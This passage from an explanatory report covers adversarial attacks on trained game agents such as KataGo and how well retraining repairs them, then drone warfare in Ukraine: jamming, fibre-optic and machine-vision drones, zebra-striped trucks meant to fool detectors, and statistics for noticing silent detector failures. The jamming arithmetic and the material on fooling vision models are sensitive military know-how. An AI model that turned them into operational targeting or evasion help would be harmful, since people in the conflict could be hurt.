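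The defences did help. The separately trained attacker in the table beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so extra search made up for much of what the retraining had missed. The 17.5% win rate against the May 2023 version comes from only 40 games, but it is far below the original attacker's 72% against an unretrained KataGo that used a hundred times as much search.

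Before anyone attacked KataGo, Andrew Lohn of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argued in *Hacking AI* (2020) that developers often can't patch a learned flaw as they would patch ordinary software. He compared the difficulty to repairing a flaw in hardware. A single rule stopped KataGo from passing too early, because a programmer could define that mistake exactly. But nobody has managed to write down what KataGo gets wrong about rings, and retraining only gives it more examples from which to generalise.

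Lohn also wrote that retraining a model generally takes more resources than finding a new attack. The evidence from Go is mixed. The new attackers needed between 5% and 26% of the computing that had gone into the nine-round version, which supports Lohn, but most of the version's computing had gone into making KataGo strong. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Repairing a known weakness therefore took relatively little computing, but the repair gave little protection against other attacks.

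### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer research on other games has had similar results, although none of it repeats the Go experiment on a 2026 version of KataGo. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers retrained agents for the strategy game StarCraft II against a fixed set of attackers. The defence collapsed once the attackers also retrained and their number changed. *GARIP* (2026) reports a similar test on Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Newly trained opponents beat the original agents, which were no longer learning, in 89–96% of games, whichever method had been used to train those agents. This is weaker evidence because the agents did not search ahead through possible moves and had not learned the game well.

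People can also find weaknesses in trained agents without a computer's help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained to play the fighting game Street Fighter defended themselves sensibly against human players, but lost fairly consistently to a defensive posture combined with well-timed low kicks. League training, in which agents train against a varied collection of opponents, made them harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness entirely.

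*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests hundreds of attack settings and finds that the strongest attacks on different defended agents overlap little. A developer who tests a retrained agent only with the attack that beat the old one will therefore probably overestimate its robustness. Training can suffer from the same problem. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, warns that the usual training set-up can produce a weak attacker, so the robot learns to handle that attacker and little else.

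Most of this research is done only in simulation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists defences for agents that act in a physical setting. Researchers tested many of these defences in MuJoCo, the simulator that Gleave and colleagues used in 2019.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo with more conventional play, winning a July 2026 match two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, so his win seems to have come from skill and the handicap rather than another ring attack.

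### OpenAI Five and DARPA's air-combat trials

The largest public test of this kind took place in April 2019. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the five-a-side video game Dota 2, had just beaten the reigning world champions 2–0 under rules that limited both sides to 17 of the game's characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the agents for a few days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games. Of the 3,193 teams that tried, 29 won a total of 42 games.

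The 29 winning teams had 13 repeat wins between them, so at least 16 teams won only once, and luck or ordinary skill may explain many of those games. But a few teams found ways to win repeatedly. The average win rate barely reflects this, because most teams never found such a method and played only a game or two. On a battlefield, other crews would copy the methods that worked. OpenAI stopped offering public games after the event, so outsiders could not test whether retraining would have fixed the weaknesses.

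By contrast, a trained agent beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated F-16 fights at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. The agent, from the company Heron Systems, had first won a competition among agents from eight teams. The rules helped the agent considerably against the pilot. The aircraft fought at close range with guns only, and the agent received exact information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides. It also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force safety rules forbid in training, so the pilot faced unfamiliar play. The pilot changed tactics in the last fight and survived longer.

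Five wins out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true win rate as low as 55%. More importantly, five fights gave the pilot very little time to look for a weakness, whereas KataGo's attackers had vastly more practice.

DARPA later put agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The last stage included close-range manoeuvring against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to about 2,000 feet. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off. DARPA did not publish a score. The flights showed that a learned agent can fly a real fighter safely under test conditions, but they were not meant to test whether a determined opponent could learn to beat it. DARPA's follow-up programme, AIR, deals with combat beyond visual range.

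### How much of this applies to war

An enemy at the front can't practice against a drone for 20 million time steps, but he may not need to, because he is usually choosing between a few crude measures rather than searching for an exact posture. Suppose netting raises a truck's chance of surviving a drone attack from 30% to 60%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, he would need about 40 attacks on netted trucks and 40 on bare ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A defender facing Molniya attacks on the scale of 2025 could collect that data quickly if someone recorded the outcomes. A measure that helps only slightly, or only in combination with others, would take far longer to find.

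An enemy who recovers a working onboard computer from a captured robot may be able to run its model on any input, as Wang and colleagues assumed their attacker could. Lohn likened an exact copy of the target model to a crashed spy drone from which an enemy could design camouflage. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, which shows that the risk is real. With a copy, an enemy could try thousands of pictures without waiting for the next attack. Pelrine's games against an unrelated bot suggest that a weakness found in one copy may also be present in others that nobody has captured.

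Success in a bench trial carries over to real use less reliably than success in a simulated game. A move in simulated Go is the same on a real board, but RAND's patterns worked far less well in the desert than on a computer. A captured model is therefore most useful for testing measures that still work when distance and light change. Unlike KataGo, battlefield robots may also have a human operator or a second sensor to catch mistakes.

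Other differences favour the attacker. Go allows only a limited set of legal moves, and Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be harder to achieve in less orderly settings. Extra search was the most effective protection in several of the Go experiments, but it needs computing power that a cheap drone lacks, and it would not help a detector that has mislabelled a picture.

A patch can be useful even if it will eventually fail. After KataGo's first retraining, Wang and colleagues had to train their attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, about one and a half times the computing used for the original. Its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered only to 47%, compared with more than 95% before the retraining. An enemy with fewer trials and no copy of the new model might need months to get that far.

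## Countermeasures against drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the first countermeasures targeted drones' radio links. Russian jammers cut drones off from their pilots, and both armies responded partly by using machine vision to guide drones at the end of the flight. In 2026, Russian crews began painting trucks to try to confuse that software. Journalists and researchers have established fairly well when many of these measures appeared, but they have much weaker evidence of how well each one worked.

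### Jamming and the first replies

A pilot's commands and the drone's video travel by radio, and many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. A jammer drowns out those signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers, describes two kinds of Russian jammer. Portable ones protect valuable equipment within about 200–300 metres, while larger ones with powerful generators cover much wider areas. Ukrainian long-range drones must also cross a belt of electronic-warfare systems about 60 kilometres wide along the border.

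A small jammer can beat a distant pilot because it is so close to the drone. In open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of jamming to wanted signal at the drone is roughly

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the power of the jammer and of the pilot's transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the drone. If both transmit with equal power, the pilot is 10 kilometres away and the jammer 250 metres away, the jamming arrives 1,600 times as strong as the commands. Better antennas and relay stations recover some of this, but the drone still tends to lose its pilot in the last few hundred metres, when it most needs steering.

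In Ukraine in 2022, jamming reduced the range of the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, and cut its contact with pilots, which damaged Skydio's reputation. The X2 transmitted on fixed frequencies because the US military requirements behind it dated from the early 2010s and reflected the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. Skydio's staff had made more than 30 visits to Ukraine by 2024, and they used what they learned to develop the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate by camera. At first the camera navigation worked only below 30 metres, because the ground shows too few distinct features from higher up. Better software and more of Skydio's own data raised the limit to 300 metres.

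Makers of cheap drones mostly changed frequency. These first-person-view (FPV) drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers through goggles showing the camera picture. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, Molloy (2026) reports that FPV pilots relied mainly on two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. The defenders needed many more jammers to cover that range, and Molloy found that coverage along the front still had gaps.

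Many pilots also moved from analogue to digital video. Anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch an analogue drone's video and see what it was heading for. Digital links can hop between frequencies, which makes them harder to intercept and jam. None of this required retraining a model, since an engineer who knows which frequency the enemy is jamming can choose another.

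Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30–50%. Jamming is one of several reasons. The video can arrive two or three seconds late, hills and buildings block the radio signal, pilots make mistakes, and moving targets are hard to hit. Friendly jamming also does damage, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. CSIS gives no success rate for similar flights without jamming, so its figures can't be used to work out how many of the failures jamming caused.

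### Fibre-optic cable and machine vision

A more thorough response was to stop depending on radio at the end of the flight. One way to do this was with a fibre-optic drone, which unrolls a hair-thin glass cable behind it. Commands and video travel through the cable, where a jammer can't reach them. The pilot keeps full control, but the drone can't fly further than its cable. Another way was to use machine-vision guidance for the last stretch of flight. According to CSIS, such software recognised targets in combat at an average range of one kilometre, well outside a 300-metre jamming zone.

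Russia began using machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drone in mid to late 2023, with uneven results. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) collects reports of lock-on failures that winter. In a video published in late January 2024, a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed hits on artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed a Lancet-3 attacking a camouflaged target.

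Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own machine-vision drones in March 2024. That summer the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that guidance algorithms were weak and said the Russians had placed jammers along the front line instead of near the drones' targets. A drone might then lose its link soon after launch, long before its camera could pick up a target to lock onto.

The makers of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance kit, dealt with jamming through an ordinary programmed function. When the signal deteriorates, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed area. The pilot can then look for a target and lock onto it. This works only if the drone has enough range to cross the jammed area.

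From mid-2024 Russian forces used fibre-optic drones on a large scale. Armies have used wire-guided missiles for decades. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Russian developers probably chose cable to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. By June 2025 Ukraine was racing to catch up in production. A fibre-optic drone also avoids the weakness of a frozen model because a person recognises the targets.

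### CSIS's estimate of strike success

CSIS estimated in a 2025 report that autonomous navigation, which here mainly means machine-vision guidance in the last stretch of flight, raised the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. The figures come from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but CSIS cites no trials or flight records.

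CSIS also reports that crews using the software often needed one or two drones per target instead of the eight or nine they had needed before, which is consistent with the estimate. If every drone has the same independent chance p of success, a crew needs an average of 1/p drones per target, which is 5 to 10 drones at 10–20% and fewer than 1.5 at 70–80%. The two figures probably come from many of the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

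CSIS says the success rate rose three- to fourfold, based on comparing 70–80% with the top of the old range. The increase is seven- to eightfold compared with 10%, but 1.4- to 2.7-fold compared with the 30–50% that skilled pilots already managed. The software may therefore help novices much more than experts. The definition of success is also generous, because crews expected the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", not on a chosen point of a tank.

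It is also unclear whether the 70–80% hit rate covers every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. If half the drones never get that far and 75% of the rest hit, the success rate per launch is 37.5%, about what a skilled pilot achieves by hand.

At least one Ukrainian manufacturer was much less impressed than CSIS's interviewees. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the company, after almost two years of testing machine-vision drones, told journalists in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on drones at the front. Guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Crews struggled to bring quadcopters within range of a target, the software had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the average range CSIS had given.

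CSIS's claim that this guidance helps is credible, because a jammer beside the target can't stop a drone by cutting a radio link it no longer needs. The size of the gain is much less certain, because some of the people who supplied the numbers also make the software, and crews may save the better-equipped drones for easier conditions. Russia's decision to put basic guidance of this kind on every mass-produced Molniya is probably better evidence that it helps than any of the percentages.

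### Tyres on Russian aircraft

Around August 2023, Russian ground crews began laying old tyres on the wings and fuselages of bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite photographed a Tu-95MS bomber with tyres on it at the Engels-2 air base on 28 August. The American defence site TWZ suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones that steer by comparing their camera view with a stored image.

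In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited tyres on wings as an example in a talk about AI models and data. Moore said that with tyres on top, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, also for TWZ, treats this as confirmation of the site's theory.

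Moore's remark supports only part of that theory. It is good evidence that tyres can confuse a trained model, since someone had presumably tried it. But a missile that matches stored images works differently from a model that has learned what aircraft look like, and Moore gave no example of a weapon that had missed because of tyres. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reports that Russian crews have also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at bases as decoys, but nobody seems to have shown that a missile has targeted one by mistake.

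### Striped trucks

The trucks were painted during a Ukrainian campaign against Russian supply lines that began in earnest in early April 2026. According to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026), the campaign relied heavily on the Hornet, a $5,000 (approximate price) American-made attack drone with a range of up to 200 kilometres. Ukraine's Azov Corps had added Starlink satellite terminals to its Hornets, which extended their range and made them harder to jam. Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war through public sources, located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. On 21 May the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson region restricted non-essential traffic on the main supply road.

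UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* notes that on 30 May the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on a Russian KamAZ truck with black-and-white stripes. Another photograph appeared on Telegram the next day, and a Russian military blogger described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones. By 1 June Newdick had found at least two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and another of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels and tyres.

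RFE/RL suggested that the second pattern might mean the camouflage was already evolving. The first report of stripes and Newdick's article were only a couple of days apart, so it is unlikely that the painters were responding to retrained Ukrainian software. More likely, different units painted their trucks differently.

The idea is old. In 1917 the artist Norman Wilkinson devised "dazzle" camouflage, which covered British ships in bold geometric shapes. Lauren Kahn of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, explains in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article from 11 June, that the shapes made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and heading from visual cues such as the angle of its bow. The crews still knew that they were looking at a ship, whereas the paint on the trucks is meant to stop the software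 from recognising a truck at all.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, because it puts the trucks outside the distribution of the drone's training data. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, thought that patterns missing from that data "would certainly have an effect" on the drone's detector. He added that developers can't simply make a detector more tolerant, because they don't want one trained on military buses to generalise to school buses.

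Humphreys expected any one paint pattern to work only briefly. Ukrainian developers would need to retrain the model on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the paint. That would favour the Russians, who could repaint a truck in an afternoon. But developers could make the training images without photographs from the front by adding invented stripes to pictures of trucks, much as Stein and colleagues did with generated camouflage. Training on many invented patterns at once might also help the model recognise trucks with the next real pattern, although the experiments with Go programs suggest that developers should not rely on this.

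Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, warned in the same France 24 article that a model retrained too heavily on one pattern may start to flag things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The trucks share roads with civilian traffic, so such a mistake could kill people.

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, would not discuss details, but its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting as well. He did not say whether these particular stripes had ever caused Ukrainian developers any trouble.

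### Reasons to think the paint does little

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on Army TV on 3 June that paint would not stop his unit from burning Russia's "zebra" trucks. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk knows what his crews can do, but he gave no figures and was speaking only days after the first photographs. He was also unlikely to tell the Russians on television if their paint was working.

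Scepticism from the other side is more telling because it goes against the speaker's interest. A Russian military blogger who had reported on the camouflage thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms in attack drones, though he added that only combat experience would show whether it worked.

Thermal cameras are one reason to doubt that the stripes work, because they detect heat from a truck's engine and body, which the paint may barely change. Marijan said that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the stripes would offer very little protection if the drones relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, was more cautious, saying the result depends on how the drone combines the two images and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature or is used with other thermal camouflage. Newdick also expects infrared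 sensors to be less affected, especially at longer wavelengths.

The other obstacle is the human operator, who can spot a striped truck far more easily than a green one. Brave1's spokesman insisted that a person always authorises a strike. In the reported procedure, the operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the Hornet then completes the attack. Some experts suspect that it can also find and attack targets entirely by itself.

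The paint could interfere with the flagging, and how much that matters depends on how closely the operator is watching. Let d be the chance that the software flags a truck, and o the chance that the operator notices a truck the software has missed. The chance that one or the other finds it is

d + (1 − d) × o

As an invented example, suppose stripes cut the software's detection rate, d, from 90% to 40%. If an attentive operator notices 80% of the trucks the software misses, the total detection rate falls only from 98% to 88%. If the operator is supervising several drones at once and notices 20% of them, it falls from 92% to 52%. Kolesnyk and Humphreys could therefore both be right. The paint may help little against a drone with its own pilot but a good deal against drones that search by themselves and call a person only when they find something.

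Once the operator has chosen the truck, stripes may help the attacker. The Molniya's guidance follows a moving patch of high contrast, and if the Hornet's works in a similar way, white stripes on dark green would be easy for it to follow. Newdick also supposes that the paint is meant to protect trucks during the search, not during the final dive. He adds that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle with them is Russian. Once drones have been successfully retrained, a striped truck could be in more danger than a plain one.

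The closest laboratory evidence also suggests a modest effect. In Stein and colleagues' tests, camouflage that left a vehicle's shape visible impaired the detector much less than foliage did. Zebra stripes have much stronger contrast than that camouflage, so they might be more or less effective.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the stripes' effect. The reports from June quote predictions. *The Economist* covered the subject in July, and Humphreys's laboratory, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, summarised the article in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). The summary contains no hit rate. It repeats Humphreys's argument about training data and adds that remote operators still fly the drones but that AI will soon take over more of the work.

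Videos of burning striped trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because drone units publish their successes and would not post footage of a drone flying past a truck without detecting it.

An analyst could still roughly estimate whether the stripes protect trucks by comparing the share of trucks on a road that have stripes with the share of trucks hit there that do. Suppose 20% of the trucks on a road have stripes, but only 10% of the trucks hit on that road do. A striped truck is then about 0.44 times as likely to be hit as a plain one, since (0.10/0.20) ÷ (0.90/0.80) ≈ 0.44. The first share could come from reconnaissance pictures of ordinary traffic and the second from strike videos. The comparison would mislead if, for example, the Russians had painted only the trucks that use the most dangerous roads and the analyst counted traffic on all roads together. Ukrainian units probably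 have the pictures needed to do this properly, and they have good reason not to publish the result.

### Russian claims about finding hidden vehicles

Russian sources claim that their own software can already detect some camouflaged targets. On 20 August 2026 Lenta.ru relayed a post by the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika about a video of a strike on a Ukrainian Humvee that carried a rocket launcher and stood under trees. According to the channel, machine vision no longer needs a vehicle's full outline and can combine less obvious signs, such as geometric details, recognisable parts, movement, and changes between video frames. The channel concluded that hiding in a wood no longer works against smart optics, though it may work against the human eye.

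The method is plausible because comparing successive frames can reveal a moving object that leaves would hide in any single frame, and a detector trained to recognise a wheel or part of a launcher doesn't need to see the rest. But a video of a strike shows only that the drone hit the vehicle, not how the drone found it. An operator may have spotted the Humvee first, or another drone may have followed it into the wood. One success also doesn't show how many vehicles under trees the software missed.

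Earlier Russian claims are a reason for caution. By February 2024, Western experts were questioning whether the Lancet-3 could recognise objects reliably. In May 2025, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that they said could strike autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War notes that, by the developers' own description, an operator still determines the target.

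### The claim of a software fix within days in 2022

In the *Australian Army Journal* article *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, West, Keene and colleagues write that in mid-2022 Russian forces introduced new camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. According to the article, soldiers and volunteer programmers retrained the model on new pictures, and within days a software patch restored the drones' ability to detect Russian positions. If this happened, it would be a rare documented case of a complete repair in the field.

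West and colleagues cite two sources for the story, and neither supports it. The first, *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (Hunder, 2024), is a Reuters article about Ukraine's archives of drone video and what developers might do with them. It does not mention camouflage, a retrained model or a patch in 2022.

The second is CSIS's 2025 report, which also does not mention the episode and makes it harder to believe. The Ukrainian team behind Avengers, the defence ministry's system for recognising equipment in video, told CSIS that it began in 2022 by training models on pictures from fixed cameras beside main roads. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, those cameras had much less to record, and the team had to start again with drone footage, in which angles, resolution and object size all varied. According to CSIS, no enterprise product in 2022 could analyse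 drone footage and classify Russian equipment. A small group of volunteers might have built something without the team's knowledge, but the journal article gives no evidence that one did.

CSIS describes a quick update to Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. Zvook needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train its model, and its engineers then update all the stations remotely. Its microphones are much easier to update than drones held by scattered crews because they stay in one place and remain connected. The drones it listens for are also not necessarily trying to disguise their sound. West and colleagues may have had good private information about the 2022 episode, but without a source, their account should not count as evidence of how quickly anyone can repair a drone's model.

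### How often the tactics change

Published estimates of the countermeasure interval, the time between one effective enemy countermeasure and the next, range from weeks to months. Maria Berlinska, head of the Ukrainian training project Victory Drones, told a defence forum in Kyiv on 25 September 2026 that front-line technology can now change within several months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). In August 2026, Molloy described innovation cycles "measured in weeks rather than months or years".

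Berlinska and Molloy may be counting different things. Berlinska was speaking of the whole technological landscape, which changes when something like the fibre-optic drone arrives. Molloy's innovation cycle could be as small as a new antenna or frequency, and it includes improvements that don't respond to any enemy move. Neither explains how to decide when one cycle ends and the next begins. Their estimates are informed judgements by people close to the war, not counts of countermeasures that worked.

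The speed of adaptation in Ukraine has varied. The first reports of stripes came about eight weeks after the campaign against trucks began in early April 2026, although the stripes count as an effective countermeasure only if they work. By 2025, drones had moved from the main radio bands of 2023 to a much wider range. The response to fibre-optic drones took longer. Russia began using them in large numbers in mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was still trying to match its production.

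A small change to a drone can therefore appear within weeks, while an army may need a year to adopt a new kind of drone. The relevant interval for a trained model lies somewhere in between and is harder to determine, because it depends on how often the enemy finds a disguise that works. Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian developments six months to a year ahead. If the technology changes every three or four months, a forecast for the coming year would have to anticipate three or four successive changes, each partly a response to how Ukraine had countered the previous one.

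## Noticing the failure and retraining the model

Humphreys expected the stripes on Russian trucks to work until Ukrainian developers retrained their model. To retrain it, the developers need labeled pictures of striped trucks, and they won't look for these until somebody notices the problem.

### Silent failures

A pilot notices when jamming cuts a drone's radio link because the screen goes blank. But if a detector misses a truck, the screen shows a road with no detection boxes, just as it would if the road were empty, and the crew may decide that the Russians have stopped using it.

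Software that chooses which video people watch can make the failure even harder to notice. Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, collects live video from many drones, and CSIS reports that algorithms help rank these streams by how much is happening in them. Flights over fairly empty fields get low priority. If camouflage hides vehicles from the software, their field looks empty and the video drops down the list, so the analysts who might have spotted them are watching other streams.

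A published accuracy figure doesn't reveal such a change unless someone keeps measuring it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its detector finds 70% of all enemy targets, in more than 100,000 video streams a month. But UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*, from October 2026, traces a figure of about 70% to a ministry statement from 2025. It seems likelier that the ministry is repeating an old measurement than that the detector has exactly kept pace with a year of new camouflage. To measure it again, people would have to search the video for targets that the software had missed.

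Attack drones leave little record of their own failures. A one-way drone destroys its camera and computer when it explodes, and jamming often cuts off its video before then. The drones without antennas that Ukrainian specialists examined in Zaporizhzhia could not transmit any images. A fibre-optic drone can send video until impact, and a reconnaissance drone overhead may film another drone's miss. Without such footage, the crew does not know what happened after launch.

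### How many strikes it takes to be sure

Suppose a unit's guided drones have been hitting 75% of their targets, and an officer suspects that the rate has fallen to 15%. These are the midpoints of CSIS's estimates with and without machine-vision guidance, so a fall that large would mean the guidance had stopped helping. The officer can use a sequential test, which weighs the evidence after every strike instead of waiting for a fixed number. After h hits and m misses, the evidence for a fall is

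Λ = (0.15/0.75)ʰ × (0.85/0.25)ᵐ = 0.2ʰ × 3.4ᵐ

Λ is how many times more likely these results are if the hit rate has fallen to 15% than if it is still 75%. Each miss multiplies Λ by 3.4, and each hit divides it by 5. Four misses in a row raise Λ from 1 to about 134.

For a fall from p₀ to p₁, the average number of strikes needed to reach 100 to 1 is roughly

ln 100 / [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))]

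Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 75% to 15% takes 4.61/0.80, or about 6 strikes. Detecting a fall from 75% to 45% takes 4.61/0.204, or about 23, because each hit or miss is much weaker evidence for one explanation over the other. Subtle countermeasures therefore last longer and can do more damage before anyone is sure of them. The stronger countermeasure saves the enemy about 3.5 targets over 6 strikes, while the weaker one saves about 7 over 23.

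These figures are favourable because they assume the officer knows the old success rate, sees every result and has guessed the size of the fall correctly. An officer who tests only for a collapse to 15% may take a very long time to notice a fall to 45%, because at 45% the average strike is slight evidence against a collapse. If half of the failed drones send no video and the officer leaves them out, detecting the fall to 45% takes about 37 launches. Counting every drone that sends no video as a miss brings this back to 23, provided that such drones always miss.

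The test can also raise false alarms. If nothing has changed, a single run has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 to 1. But an officer who watches all year has to keep restarting the test, and could get a false alarm as often as once every 100 strikes on average. A large unit might get one every few days. Raising the threshold to 10,000 to 1 would make false alarms far rarer, but would double the average number of strikes needed to detect a fall, to about 12 for the large fall and 45 for the small one.

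A countermeasure is hardest to detect when only some of the enemy's vehicles carry it. Suppose painted stripes cut the success rate of strikes from 75% to 15%, but only a fifth of the trucks have them. The overall rate then falls to 63%, and an officer who looks only at the total needs about 131 strikes to detect the drop. An officer who records each truck's paint and tests the striped trucks separately needs about 6 strikes on striped trucks, or roughly 30 in all. Pooling results from many crews provides evidence sooner, but it can hide a tactic that the enemy is using in just one sector.

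All of this assumes that the drone attacked something. If it never detects a truck, there is no strike to record, and the success rate among the remaining strikes may stay at 75%. An analyst would have to check the detector by watching a random sample of video and noting which trucks the software had flagged. If the detector's rate has fallen from 90% to 40%, as in the invented example of the striped trucks, the same calculation gives 100-to-1 evidence of the drop after about six trucks. On a quiet road, finding six trucks could take many hours of video.

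### The first pictures of a new tactic

An enemy usually tries a countermeasure on a few vehicles before adopting it widely. Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. If a tenth of those vehicles had been striped, the strikes would have supplied 13 different examples that month. Reconnaissance drones see many more trucks than attack drones hit, but their video is useful for retraining only after a person has found the striped trucks in it, because the detector may be missing them. Examples become plentiful once the countermeasure has spread, but by then it is also saving more trucks.

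Counting pictures overstates how much a model can learn from them. A camera that films one truck for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 pictures, nearly all alike. When n pictures come in groups of m and pictures in the same group have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent pictures they are worth:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If pictures of the same truck have a correlation of 0.9, 3,000 pictures of ten trucks provide about as much information as 11 independent pictures, while 300 pictures of a hundred trucks provide about as much as 107. Statisticians devised the formula for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide to training, but it suggests that developers should seek more trucks, places and kinds of weather before more frames.

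Once someone has recognised a striped truck, people can search old video for others. Software can shorten the search by grouping similar pictures, so that an analyst sees odd-looking objects together rather than one at a time. *Arize Ai — AMMO*, a catalogue entry from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, lists this function in a commercial system for maintaining military models. The entry is a product description and gives no figures for how much sooner anyone found a new target.

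### Labelling

To label a picture, a person draws a box round each object and picks its name from an agreed list. This is simple but easy to do inconsistently. If one volunteer labels a truck under netting "truck" and another leaves it out, training rewards the model for finding such trucks in some pictures and penalises it for doing so in others. The Ukrainian defence ministry's Avengers team therefore wrote common rules, which CSIS says cover image resolution, the season and other details. Volunteers and private companies helped with the labelling because the ministry had too few people.

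The people retraining the model must also decide how to label examples of a new tactic. Labeling a striped truck "truck" adds to what the model has already learned about trucks. A separate label leaves fewer examples under each label, but the software could then count striped trucks separately, which the officer needs for the sequential test.

In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), "Walrus", a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said that labelling and cleaning the data, along with training, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of developing a good model. Walrus considered the quality of the data and labels far more important than the quality of the model. This applies most clearly to a model built from scratch. Repairing an existing model can take only a modest amount of work. At 30 seconds a picture, labelling 3,000 pictures would take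 25 hours, which five people could finish in a day. Obtaining 3,000 sufficiently different pictures would probably take much longer.

### Ukraine's data collections

Ukraine has far more video than its developers can label. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. By March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones were recording many terabytes a day. But the quality was uneven, and units kept their files in separate databases.

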